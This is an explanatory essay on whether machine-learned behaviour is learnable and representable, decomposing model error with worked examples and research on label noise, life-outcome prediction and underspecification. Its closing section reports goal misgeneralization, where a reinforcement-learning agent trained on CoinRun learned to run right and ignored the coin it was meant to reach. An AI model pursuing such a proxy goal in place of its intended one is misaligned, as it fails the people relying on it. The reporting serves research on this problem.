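# Is the behaviour learnable, and can the model represent it? Checking two assumptions behind machine learning

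## The two assumptions and the four sources of error

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. An engineer collects inputs with their correct answers, chooses a family of adjustable functions (today usually a neural network), and runs an algorithm that adjusts the function until its outputs fit the examples. This is useful because many rules are too complicated to write down, but it leaves whoever must approve the finished component without a rule to compare it against.

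Engineers who build a component with machine learning rely on two assumptions, often without stating them. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) describe both in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA technical memorandum. They write that the decision to use machine learning implies that "the desired functionality can be learned from data", and that choosing a particular algorithm further assumes that it can reproduce the system accurately with the structure the engineer has given it. These properties are usually called learnability, which concerns what an algorithm can learn from data, and expressivity, which concerns what a family of functions can represent, regardless of which function training finds.

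Van Wesel and Goodloe list two further assumptions about the algorithm. The first is that the cost function is good enough to produce good behaviour. The second is that training reaches a global optimum and does not get stuck in a local one, where no small adjustment improves the setting although a better one exists elsewhere. They place all of these in a hierarchy with assumptions about the data, the hardware and the environment. Stated like this, each assumption either holds or fails. But almost no trained model reproduces its target perfectly, so in practice a checker needs to know how far off the model is and why. Learning theory helps with this by splitting a model's error into parts with different causes.

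### A problem small enough to work out by hand

Suppose a component receives one number between 0 and 1, say a scaled pressure reading, and should output 1 if the reading lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and 0 otherwise. This rule is the target, the behaviour that the model is meant to reproduce. The input distribution is uniform, so a reading is equally likely to fall in any two intervals of equal length. A random fault flips 5% of the recorded labels.

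The engineer does not know the rule, but has a list of readings with their recorded labels, called the training set, and a separate list held back to measure the result, called the test set. A loss is a number for how bad an output is when the label is known. Here the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error of a model, written R, is its expected loss over the whole input distribution (learning theorists call it "risk"). With this loss, R is the probability that the model's output differs from the recorded label. The fraction of mistakes on a training set or test set is only an estimate of R.

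The remaining choice is the model class, the set of all functions that the chosen architecture can compute as its parameters vary. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (Simeone, 2018) uses two simple classes, thresholds and intervals. A threshold outputs 1 for every reading at or above some number θ, and an interval outputs 1 for every reading between two numbers a and b.

To find the errors, let e be the fraction of inputs on which a model disagrees with the target, and η the rate at which the fault flips labels. The model disagrees with a recorded label in two situations: the model is wrong and the label is intact, or the model is right and the fault has flipped the label. Adding the two probabilities gives the formula that Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, derives:

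R = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e

With η = 0.05 this is 0.05 + 0.9e. The target has e = 0, so its error is 0.05. No function of the reading can do better, because the reading can't be used to tell which labels the fault flipped. The best threshold is 0.25. It is right for readings up to 0.75 and wrong on the top quarter of the range, so e = 0.25 and its error is 0.05 + 0.225 = 0.275. Moving it in either direction adds mistakes. The best interval, from 0.25 to 0.75, has an error of 0.05.

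The formula also shows that R rises steadily with e as long as the fault flips fewer than half the labels. Purely random flips like these therefore make every model look worse but don't change the models' ranking.

### What "learnable" means

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defined learnability precisely for classes of programs that answer yes or no. A class is learnable if a single algorithm can, with high probability, output a program that is almost always right, for every program in the class and every distribution of examples. The algorithm's running time must grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy demanded. In the original version, the output program could never wrongly answer yes but could miss a small fraction of the true cases. Valiant noted that other settings might call for allowing errors in both directions. The definition is now called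 "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

In the form that Simeone gives, one first picks an accuracy ε and a permitted failure rate δ. A class is PAC learnable if, for every such choice, there is a finite number of examples from which some learning algorithm achieves

P[ R(trained model) ≤ R(best model in the class) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

whatever the distribution. The probability is over the luck of the draw in the training set. For the intervals above, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 would mean that at least 95 training sets in 100 lead to an interval with an error of 0.07 or less.

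Learnability in this sense belongs to a class of functions and not to a single behaviour. A class that contains one function is learnable from no data at all, because there is nothing to choose. So the statement "this behaviour can be learned" is incomplete until someone names the alternatives from which the data must distinguish it. Some classes are too rich for any amount of data. Simeone's extreme case is the class of all functions from the real numbers to {0, 1}, where the labels at any number of points carry no information about the label anywhere else. A less obvious case is the class of functions that output 1 when sin(wx) is positive. It has one adjustable number, w, and is still not PAC learnable, so counting parameters is not a safe test. (The measure that does work, the VC dimension, belongs with the calculation of how many examples a class needs.)

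Simeone's definition leaves out computing time, which is central to Valiant's. Ciphers show why this difference matters. Suppose a cipher resists an attacker who can choose messages and see their encryptions. A small circuit computes the cipher, so a model class that contains all small circuits contains the cipher too. But an algorithm that learned the cipher from examples in feasible time would break it. If such ciphers exist, a model class can therefore be expressive enough to contain a function that is infeasible to learn. Valiant called this evidence circumstantial because the existence of such ciphers is a conjecture.

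The converse also fails, because PAC learning compares the trained model with the best model *in the class*, which may be poor. Thresholds are PAC learnable, but in the pressure example the guarantee for them is an error of at most 0.275 + ε. A trained component can meet that guarantee and still give the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.

A problem is realizable if the target lies inside the model class, as it does for intervals. Learning is agnostic if it does not assume this and aims only to come close to the best member of the class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1992) explained the name in *Toward efficient agnostic learning* by saying that the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature "has a simple or succinct explanation". Simeone's definition of realizable also requires noise-free labels, so that some model in the class fits every example, while Diochnos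 applies the word to the target before any noise. Under Simeone's definition, the 5% of flipped labels would make even the interval problem agnostic. When the target is a physical process or a human judgement, usually nobody can show that it lies inside the class, so a guarantee that depends on realizability needs a separate argument to support it.

### Splitting the error

Four functions are enough to take a model's error apart:

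- the best possible predictor, with no restriction on its form;
- the best model in the class;
- the best fit, meaning the model in the class with the lowest average loss on the training set;
- the trained model, which is whatever the training algorithm returned.

Start from the error of the trained model, then subtract and add back the errors of the other three:

R(trained) = R(best possible)
 + [R(best in class) − R(best possible)]
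 + [R(best fit) − R(best in class)]
 + [R(trained) − R(best fit)]

Everything on the right except R(trained) cancels, so this is an identity and assumes only that the four functions exist. The lines are, in order, the irreducible error, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. An older split had no optimisation term because it assumed that training finds the best fit. Bottou and Bousquet added the term in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* because finding the best fit exactly often takes too much computation, and the computing time is sometimes better used to process more examples.

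Now suppose that someone trains a threshold on the pressure data and its error is 0.29. The irreducible error of 0.05 and the approximation error of 0.225 add up to 0.275, which leaves 0.015 for estimation and optimisation error. To split this remainder, we need to know which threshold fits the training set best. Suppose an exhaustive search shows that θ = 0.26 makes the fewest mistakes on this set. Its error is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.284. The estimation error is then 0.284 − 0.275 = 0.009, because the best fit to a finite training set was a slightly wrong threshold. The optimisation error is 0.29 − 0.284 = 0.006, because training stopped before it reached θ = 0.26.

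An engineer who saw only the error of 0.29 might collect more data or train for longer. Together, these can reduce the error by at most 0.015. Changing the model class reduces it far more, even if the new model is fitted rather badly. For example, an interval from 0.26 to 0.74 misses 2% of the inputs and has an error of 0.068.

Rosenberg (2018) points out in *Excess Risk Decomposition* that the optimisation error can be negative. If the best fit had been θ = 0.27, with an error of 0.293, then a training run that stopped short at an error of 0.29 would have an optimisation error of −0.003. This is possible because the best fit has, by definition, the lowest error on the training set, but not necessarily on the input distribution.

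Expressivity concerns one of the four terms, the approximation error. The other three bear on learnability in van Wesel and Goodloe's broad sense. The irreducible error depends on whether the inputs carry the information, the estimation error on whether there are enough examples, and the optimisation error on whether the algorithm finds what the examples support. PAC learnability is narrower. It limits the estimation error and, with Valiant's condition on running time, the optimisation error, but it doesn't limit the irreducible error, since a class can be PAC learnable even when the labels are decided by coin toss. The memorandum makes two further assumptions. The one about local optima amounts to assuming that the optimisation error is small. The one about the cost function isn't covered by the four terms, which take the loss as given.

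Satisfying one assumption can also make the other harder to satisfy. A larger class has a smaller approximation error, but there are more candidates to tell apart using the same training set, so the estimation error tends to grow. Rosenberg measured this on an artificial problem with an irreducible error of 0.1, using decision trees (models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions) trained on 1,024 examples. Trees up to four questions deep had an approximation error of 0.025, and estimation and optimisation together added about 0.019, for a total of 0.144. Trees up to eight questions deep had an approximation error of only 0.002, but the other two terms rose to about 0.06 and the total to 0.162. With 8,192 examples, the total for the deeper trees fell to 0.121, so the best depth depends on how much data there is.

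Very large neural networks often learn well with far more parameters than examples, although the classical trade-off suggests they should fail. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that the trade-off does not prove they will fail, because what grows with the size of the class is an upper bound on the error, not necessarily the error itself. A network's parameter count alone is therefore not a good reason to reject it. The trade-off also differs from the more familiar one between bias and variance. *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) shows that the two splits are different, though connected.

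Theorems about deep networks are usually inequalities. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the expected error above the irreducible level by the sum of the approximation error, twice the expected value of the largest gap between training error and true error anywhere in the class, and the expected amount by which training falls short of the best fit in the class, measured on the training set. Many published analyses set the last term to zero. Their bounds apply to an ideal network that fits the training data as well as its class allows, so applying them to a real network requires a separate argument about training.

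Nobody can compute the four terms exactly outside artificial problems, because doing so requires knowing the true distribution, the best possible predictor and the best model in the class. Rosenberg makes the same point and builds an example for that reason. In practice, a checker bounds some terms, estimates others by experiment, and relies on argument for the rest.

### One distribution and one loss

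Every number above applies to one input distribution and one loss. The interval from 0.26 to 0.74 had an error of 0.068 on the original inputs, close to the best achievable 0.05. If all the readings fell between 0.25 and 0.26, it would output 0 every time while the target is 1, so its error would be 0.95. Only 1% of the original inputs fall in that band, so a test set of 1,000 readings would contain about ten of them. The measured error gives no information about readings below 0 or above 1.

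Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. The PAC guarantee assumes there is no such shift, because it requires the examples for training and for judging the result to come from the same source. Van Wesel and Goodloe consider the assumption of identically distributed data always invalid to some degree.

The approximation error also depends on the distribution. If all readings fell between 0 and 0.5, a threshold at 0.25 would agree with the target on all of them, and the class of thresholds would have no approximation error even though it does not contain the target. A claim that an architecture "can represent the system" may therefore hold only for a limited operating range and become false when that range widens.

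Changing the loss can have an equally large effect, so anyone who splits an error has to justify the loss first. Suppose the loss is 20 for a missed 1 and 1 for a false alarm. Outside the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, 5% of the recorded labels are 1, so the average loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 for an output of 0 and 0.95 for an output of 1. The best possible predictor now outputs 1 everywhere. A threshold at 0 does the same, so the approximation error of 0.225 disappears, but the component can no longer tell readings apart.

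With the distribution and the loss fixed, each source of error leads to its own question:

| Source of error | Assumption it tests | Trained threshold (total 0.29) | Question for the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | Learnability | 0.05 | Do the inputs carry enough information to determine the output? |
| Approximation | Expressivity | 0.225 | Does the model class contain something close enough to the target? |
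| Estimation | Learnability | 0.009 | Do the examples single out a good model, and are there enough of them? |
| Optimisation | Learnability | 0.006 | Does training find a model about as good as the best fit? |

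## Checking that the inputs can predict the output

A model can use only the information in its inputs. When two situations produce identical inputs but require different outputs, every model gets at least one of them wrong. This unavoidable error is called the irreducible error, and neither a larger model nor more examples of the same kind can reduce it.

In the pressure component example, suppose for now that there are no faulty labels, and that readings above 0.75 should give a 1 when a certain valve is open, which it is 40% of the time, and a 0 when it is closed. The valve position is not among the inputs. The best output for these readings is 0, which is wrong 40% of the time. They make up a quarter of all readings, so the irreducible error is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Collecting more readings would not reduce this error, but adding a valve sensor as an input would bring it to zero.

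In general, let p(x) be the probability that the correct label is 1 when the input is x. The best possible predictor picks the likelier label, so

irreducible error = average over all inputs of min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

When the output is a number and the loss is the squared difference, the irreducible error is the variance of the outcome among cases with identical inputs. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate this variance from "learning error", which combines the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. They point out that the irreducible error can fall only if the task changes, for example through new inputs or a different outcome.

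Nobody knows p(x), which makes the irreducible error difficult to determine. Any model's test error is an upper limit on the irreducible error, apart from luck in the test set, because no model can beat the best possible predictor. A lower limit is much harder to find because it has to hold even for models nobody has tried. Every method for finding one therefore needs an extra assumption.

### Labelling the same items several times

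If experts could state p(x) for a sample of items, the formula above would give the irreducible error directly. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) propose this average in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* It requires neither a trained model nor the inputs, so a hospital could use its doctors' stated confidence without storing patient data. With exact probabilities for n items, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.021.

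People rarely state exact probabilities, so the usual substitute is to ask several people to label each item and use the share who answer yes. This makes the estimate of the irreducible error too low. Suppose p(x) is 0.6 for every item, so the irreducible error is 0.4. With three labellers, 28% of the items get a unanimous vote and count as having no error. The other 72% have one dissenting vote and count as having an error of 1/3, so the estimate is 0.24. With one labeller it would be 0. Labelling more items doesn't correct this, but with 50 labellers per item the estimate rises to about 0.395.

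Ishida and colleagues prove a limit on this bias, but the limit is loose. For 10,000 items and 50 labellers, it allows a bias of 0.41, even though the irreducible error of a yes-or-no task can't exceed 0.5. They also give a correction that removes the bias by averaging the share of votes against each item's more likely label, which gives 0.4 in the example. But this requires knowing the more likely label for every item, which means already knowing the best possible predictor on those items.

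An experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, shows a different problem. About 50 people had labelled each test image for an earlier project. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two groups, such as animals and artifacts, in four different ways. In all four, an image model called the Vision Transformer had a test error below the estimated irreducible error, which is impossible if the estimate is right. They suspected that the model had overfitted to the test set, but its error was also below the estimate on a newly collected test set.

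The researchers attributed this to the labels. The 50 people saw images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and were often unsure. The original labels were more certain because they came from the search terms used to find the pictures. When the researchers instead drew the test labels from the 50 people's votes, the model's error equalled the estimate or slightly exceeded it. An estimate from repeated labelling therefore applies only to labels produced by the same kind of people under the same conditions.

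Agreement among labellers can also mislead. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) notes that medical images may contain signs of disease that automated systems can detect but medical experts can't. If every expert labels such an image healthy, the method treats the wrong label as certain.

### Label noise

Wrong labels raise the measured floor even when the inputs determine the correct output completely. If a fault flips labels at random at a known rate η, rearranging the formula from the pressure example gives a model's error against the truth:

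e = (R − η)/(1 − 2η)

With η = 0.05, a measured error of 0.14 corresponds to a true error of 0.10. In the original pressure example, the irreducible error of 0.05 came entirely from the recording fault, so the remedy would be a better recorder, not a new sensor.

The noise rate is usually unknown. Diochnos shows how to estimate an upper bound on it from a separate set of examples, assuming the model class contains the target. The best model in the class then disagrees with the labels only where the labels are wrong. For intervals in the pressure example, this gives the correct rate of 5%. The class of thresholds doesn't contain the target, and its lowest disagreement rate is 27.5%. An engineer who took that as the noise rate would blame the recorder for mistakes that come from the model class.

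Noise that depends on the input is more dangerous. Suppose the recorder works perfectly except between 0.25 and 0.30, where it always writes 0 instead of 1. It still gets 5% of the labels wrong. But now the recorded labels follow an exact rule, so the measured irreducible error is zero, and the interval that fits best runs from 0.30 to 0.75. The model learns the fault, and a test set from the same recorder shows no mistakes. Repeating the measurement reveals the problem only if the second measurement comes from a different instrument.

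### Comparing each item with its nearest neighbour

Repeated labelling works for judgements, but many targets are events that happen only once. For example, nobody can repeat a patient's operation 50 times to see how often an infection follows. The alternative is to find two cases with nearly the same inputs and check whether their outcomes agree.

Cover and Hart turned this into a bound in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (1967). Their rule gives each new item the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited data the two inputs become practically identical, so both labels are 1 with the same probability p, and they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all inputs gives, for two classes,

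R\* ≤ R(nearest neighbour) ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*)

where R\* is the irreducible error. Solving the right-hand inequality for R\* gives a lower limit:

R\* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2R(nearest neighbour)))/2

In the valve example, neighbours above 0.75 disagree with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and other neighbours always agree. The nearest-neighbour error is therefore 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12. The bound puts the irreducible error between 0.064 and 0.12, and the true value is 0.1.

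The theory assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, the neighbours are not identical, so their labels differ more often than the theory allows for. The estimated lower limit on the error is then too high, and a solvable task can look impossible. The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. Lundberg and colleagues studied a survey with 12,942 variables per family. Even if each variable were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The result also depends on the similarity measure, because irrelevant inputs can make similar cases appear far apart. Duplicates have the opposite effect to a finite sample. If the training set contains a copy of a test item, as Ishida and colleagues note for CIFAR-10, that copy is the item's nearest neighbour and the estimated error is too low.

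### Estimating a linear signal before there is enough data to learn it

Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, ask the narrower question of how much of the output's variance the best linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) could explain. They show that one can often estimate this from far fewer examples than it takes to find the model.

Assume first that the output and each of the d inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the inputs are uncorrelated. Write β for the list of weights in the best linear model. The share of variance it explains is then the sum of the squared weights, β·β. For a single example, the output y times the inputs x is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of β. For two different examples, the product

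y₁y₂(x₁·x₂)

is therefore an unbiased estimate of β·β. The method averages this product over all pairs of examples. A sample of 1,000 examples contains 499,500 pairs, enough to pin down one number even when it is too small to pin down 10,000 separate weights.

With n examples, the estimate's error is on the order of √(d + n)/n, multiplied by a constant that depends on the data and the confidence required. For d = 10,000 and n = 1,000, √(d + n)/n is about 0.1. The estimate needs a number of examples proportional to √d, while learning the weights needs a number proportional to d, which here is on the order of 10,000.

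This is useful for deciding which new inputs to measure. Kong and Valiant give the example of a disease study with genetic and epigenetic data on a few hundred patients. That may be too few to train a good predictor, but enough to estimate which kind of data would improve the predictor more if the researchers collected it from more patients. They also tested the method on 150,000 wine reviews, predicting each wine's score from its tasting notes, and found the results promising. However, they used the full set of unlabelled reviews to rescale the inputs, and a small project may not have a comparable set.

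If the correlations between inputs are unknown, the number of examples needed rises towards d as the required precision increases. Kong and Valiant prove that, without assumptions about the correlations or the size of the weights, a sample much smaller than d can't distinguish a perfect linear relationship from pure noise. Their guarantee for yes-or-no outputs is more restrictive, since it assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that the labels follow a particular probability formula.

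A low estimate also doesn't show that the inputs lack information. For example, if the output is the parity of several random bits (whether the number of ones is odd), the inputs determine it completely, yet a linear model explains none of the variance. A high estimate is more informative because it shows that the inputs can predict much of the output.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Another way to look for a limit on predictive accuracy is to give many teams the same task and see how accurate their predictions get. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a competition of this kind, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The competition ran from March to August 2017 and received valid submissions from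 160 teams.

The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's grade point average;
- the child's grit, a measure of perseverance;
- whether the household had been evicted;
- the household's material hardship;
- whether the main caregiver had been laid off;
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training.

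Teams saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers withheld the rest, using part for a public leaderboard and part for the final scoring. They scored each submission by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the training average.

The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers built a simple baseline model with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or a close proxy, measured at age 9. This baseline was only slightly worse than the best submissions and beat many of the others.

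The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were very similar. Even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The size of an error depended mostly on which family the teams were predicting and hardly at all on the method. This makes it unlikely that one bad choice of model explains the low scores. But the similarity doesn't prove that the scores were close to the irreducible limit, because every team learned from the same set of about 2,121 families. With so few cases and so many variables, they may all have missed the same patterns.

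Lundberg and colleagues later looked for the reasons in 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They focused on children whose grades were much better or much worse than the most accurate model had predicted. The main interviewer for each family did not know the predicted or actual grades.

Some of the causes came after the last input survey, at age 9, so the inputs could not have recorded them. The father of a girl given the pseudonym Bella died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His average that term was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15.

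Other causes were already present at age 9, but the survey missed them or recorded them too crudely. Lola had neighbours and relatives who got her to school and helped her enrol in a better one. Her average was 3.75, while the predicted average was 3.04. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's average was 1.25, while the predicted average was 2.71.

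A better survey could in principle have recorded what happened to Lola and Hennessey, but the interviews did not reveal a short list of missing questions that would have improved predictions for most children. Each added variable would also have made the patterns harder to learn from the same number of families. Because people were explaining known results years later, the interviews can't show how much of the total error each cause produced. They do show that no model trained on data up to age 9 could have eliminated all of it.

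### Whether richer records help

One reply to the Challenge is that a survey of a few thousand families is a poor test, and larger, more detailed records would do better. Savcisens and colleagues (2024) tried this with life2vec, a model trained on sequences of life events from Danish national registers. These registers cover far more people than a survey, which reduces the estimation error, but they reduce the irreducible error only if they also record something relevant that the survey left out.

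A comparison of birth predictions suggests that this second point matters a great deal. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report that Sivak and colleagues predicted births and adoptions better from a small survey than from a large population register, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.

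Cantrell and colleagues also checked whether the Challenge's six outcomes were unusually difficult to predict. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 variables, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model predicted no better than the training average.

A few outcomes were much more predictable, but mostly from one or two inputs. Household income had an R² of 0.53, and a model with a single input did equally well. The child's height had an R² of 0.62, and a model with two inputs, sex and height percentile at age 9, matched it. Across all outcomes, the median gain from the full procedure over a single input was 0.01. Outcomes that combined several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict than others, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected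 this, because random variation in the individual answers partly cancels out.

These results come from one study, which used standard methods and a six-year gap. Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer models pretrained on many other datasets, and they say it is an open question how well these would do. A shorter gap would probably make prediction easier, since fewer unexpected events can happen in between. Physical systems can have similar limits. *As good as it gets?* gives the example of weather, which is virtually impossible to predict more than two weeks ahead because small differences in the starting conditions grow quickly.

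### Systems whose target was not predictable

Some developers have sold or proposed systems without showing that the inputs could predict the target. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, analysed 283 reported failures and classed some of the tasks as impossible. They call a task *conceptually* impossible when there is no plausible connection between the inputs and the target. In their main example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a system in 2020 that was supposed to recognise criminality from a person's face.

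A low test error would not justify such a system. If police stop people partly because of how they look, appearance will help predict who has a criminal record, even if it has no connection with committing crimes. Wang and colleagues make the same point about tools that predict whether a defendant will offend again. Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so these tools are trained on arrests, and their measured accuracy is for predicting arrests rather than crimes.

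Raji and colleagues call a task *practically* impossible when suitable data don't exist or the developer can't get them. They put many predictive policing tools in this group because accurate data on when and where crimes occur don't exist. They also include IBM's attempts to support cancer treatment. One version learned from invented patients instead of real ones and gave "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations.

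Wang and colleagues collected 47 examples of systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them, and examined eight closely. One of the eight was COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. They cite Dressel and Farid, who found that a linear model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS with its 137, and that people with little or no experience of criminal justice did about as well. This suggests that the other 135 inputs added very little, though it doesn't prove that reoffending is unpredictable from any data.

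Their sepsis example is less clear. In 2017, the healthcare software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Wang and colleagues count this as a limit to prediction, while Raji and colleagues use it as an example of insufficient testing before release. The second reading seems safer, because a model may fail in new hospitals when their data differs from its training data (a distribution shift), so the failure alone doesn't show that the inputs lack the information needed to predict sepsis.

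There is too little published evidence to judge many other products. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, has reported AUC values from 0.68 to 0.81. Its researchers wrote that anything above 0.60 suggests a model can separate two groups "fairly well", but Wang and colleagues found that they gave no evidence for that standard. Until now, critics have had to prove that these systems cause harm. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should instead have to justify the systems before anyone uses them.

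## Checking that the data single out the wanted behaviour

Even when the inputs fully determine the correct output, several functions can fit every training example equally well and still give different outputs on other inputs. A target is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one function that fits, or only functions whose differences don't matter. If the target isn't identifiable, more examples of the same kind can't single it out, because the remaining functions would fit them too.

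Consider an alarm with two yes-or-no inputs. Input a is 1 when the pressure is too high, and input b is 1 when a pump is running. The alarm should sound exactly when a is 1. At the site that supplied the training data, the pump always ran when the pressure was too high and never at other times. The only input pairs in the data are therefore (0, 0), with the label 0, and (1, 1), with the label 1. Four rules fit these data perfectly:

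| Rule for sounding the alarm | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Error at the training site | Error at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is 1 (the target) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b is 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5% |

The last column assumes that (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 5% of the cases at the new site. Neither a million more examples nor a test set from the old site would show which rule is right, but one correctly labelled example of each missing pair would rule out all three wrong rules.

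Rare pairs can cause nearly as much trouble as missing ones. If the two inputs disagreed in 0.1% of cases at the training site, the pump rule would have an error of only 0.1% there, and a test set of 1,000 cases would have a 37% chance of containing no disagreement.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show the same problem in a model with just two unknown numbers. In a standard model of epidemics, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which people stay infectious. Early on, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore reveal this difference but not the two numbers. For example, growth of 0.1 per day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10, but it also fits β = 0.6 with D = 2. The largest share of the population infected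 at one time is

1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD)

which is about 15% for the first pair of numbers and 1.5% for the second. In the researchers' simulation, two fits to the same early data predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the value of D at which the fitting algorithm started determined which prediction came out. The simulated data came from the epidemic model itself, so the target was certainly in the model class. What was missing was a different kind of data, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

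### Same test score, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on the training distribution. To detect this, they repeat training with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters. They check that the models score about equally on the ordinary test set, then compare them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

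They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. They also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from about 300 million other images. The table gives the average accuracy on four tests, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
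| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet, with objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed in accuracy more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary images were a poor guide to which copies would do well on the altered ones. BiT was much more accurate throughout, but its copies differed more on images with altered contrast than those of ResNet-50 did, so a larger model and more data did not remove the problem.

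The researchers found similar differences in language models. They trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' scores and human judgements was between 0.87 and 0.90 for all 100 models. The researchers then measured how closely each model's association of occupations with men or women followed American employment statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to how well the model matched human judgements. They also tested ten copies of a model that detects eye disease, and the copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

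Failures caused by underspecification need a different remedy from those where the training data reward the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks contained information about the doctors' diagnoses, so the best predictor on those data had to use them. Every retrained copy would tend to make the same mistake, so an engineer would have to remove the marks. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model with the right behaviour can score as well as any other, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

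Retraining is a useful check when the copies disagree, but agreement proves little. In the alarm example, an algorithm that happened to favour input b would learn the pump rule every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gives evidence of this from code-writing models. The models wrote ten programs for each of a set of short tasks with incomplete descriptions. On between 50% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the setting, all ten programs behaved identically, so looking for disagreement would not have revealed that those descriptions were incomplete.

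A more direct check is to write down plausible rival rules and search the data for cases where they give different answers. If there are none, the engineer has to collect or construct some.

### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

The best-known demonstration comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

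The training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repetition of the experiment in which agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level, even though the training coins were spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level.

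The original behaviour was consistent across random seeds, so comparing retrained copies would not have revealed it. Testing on more levels doesn't help either if the intended goal and a rival goal require the same behaviour on those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates such levels from those where the two goals require different behaviour. Where the required behaviour was the same, agents scored well under nearly every training method, including agents that had learned the rival goal.

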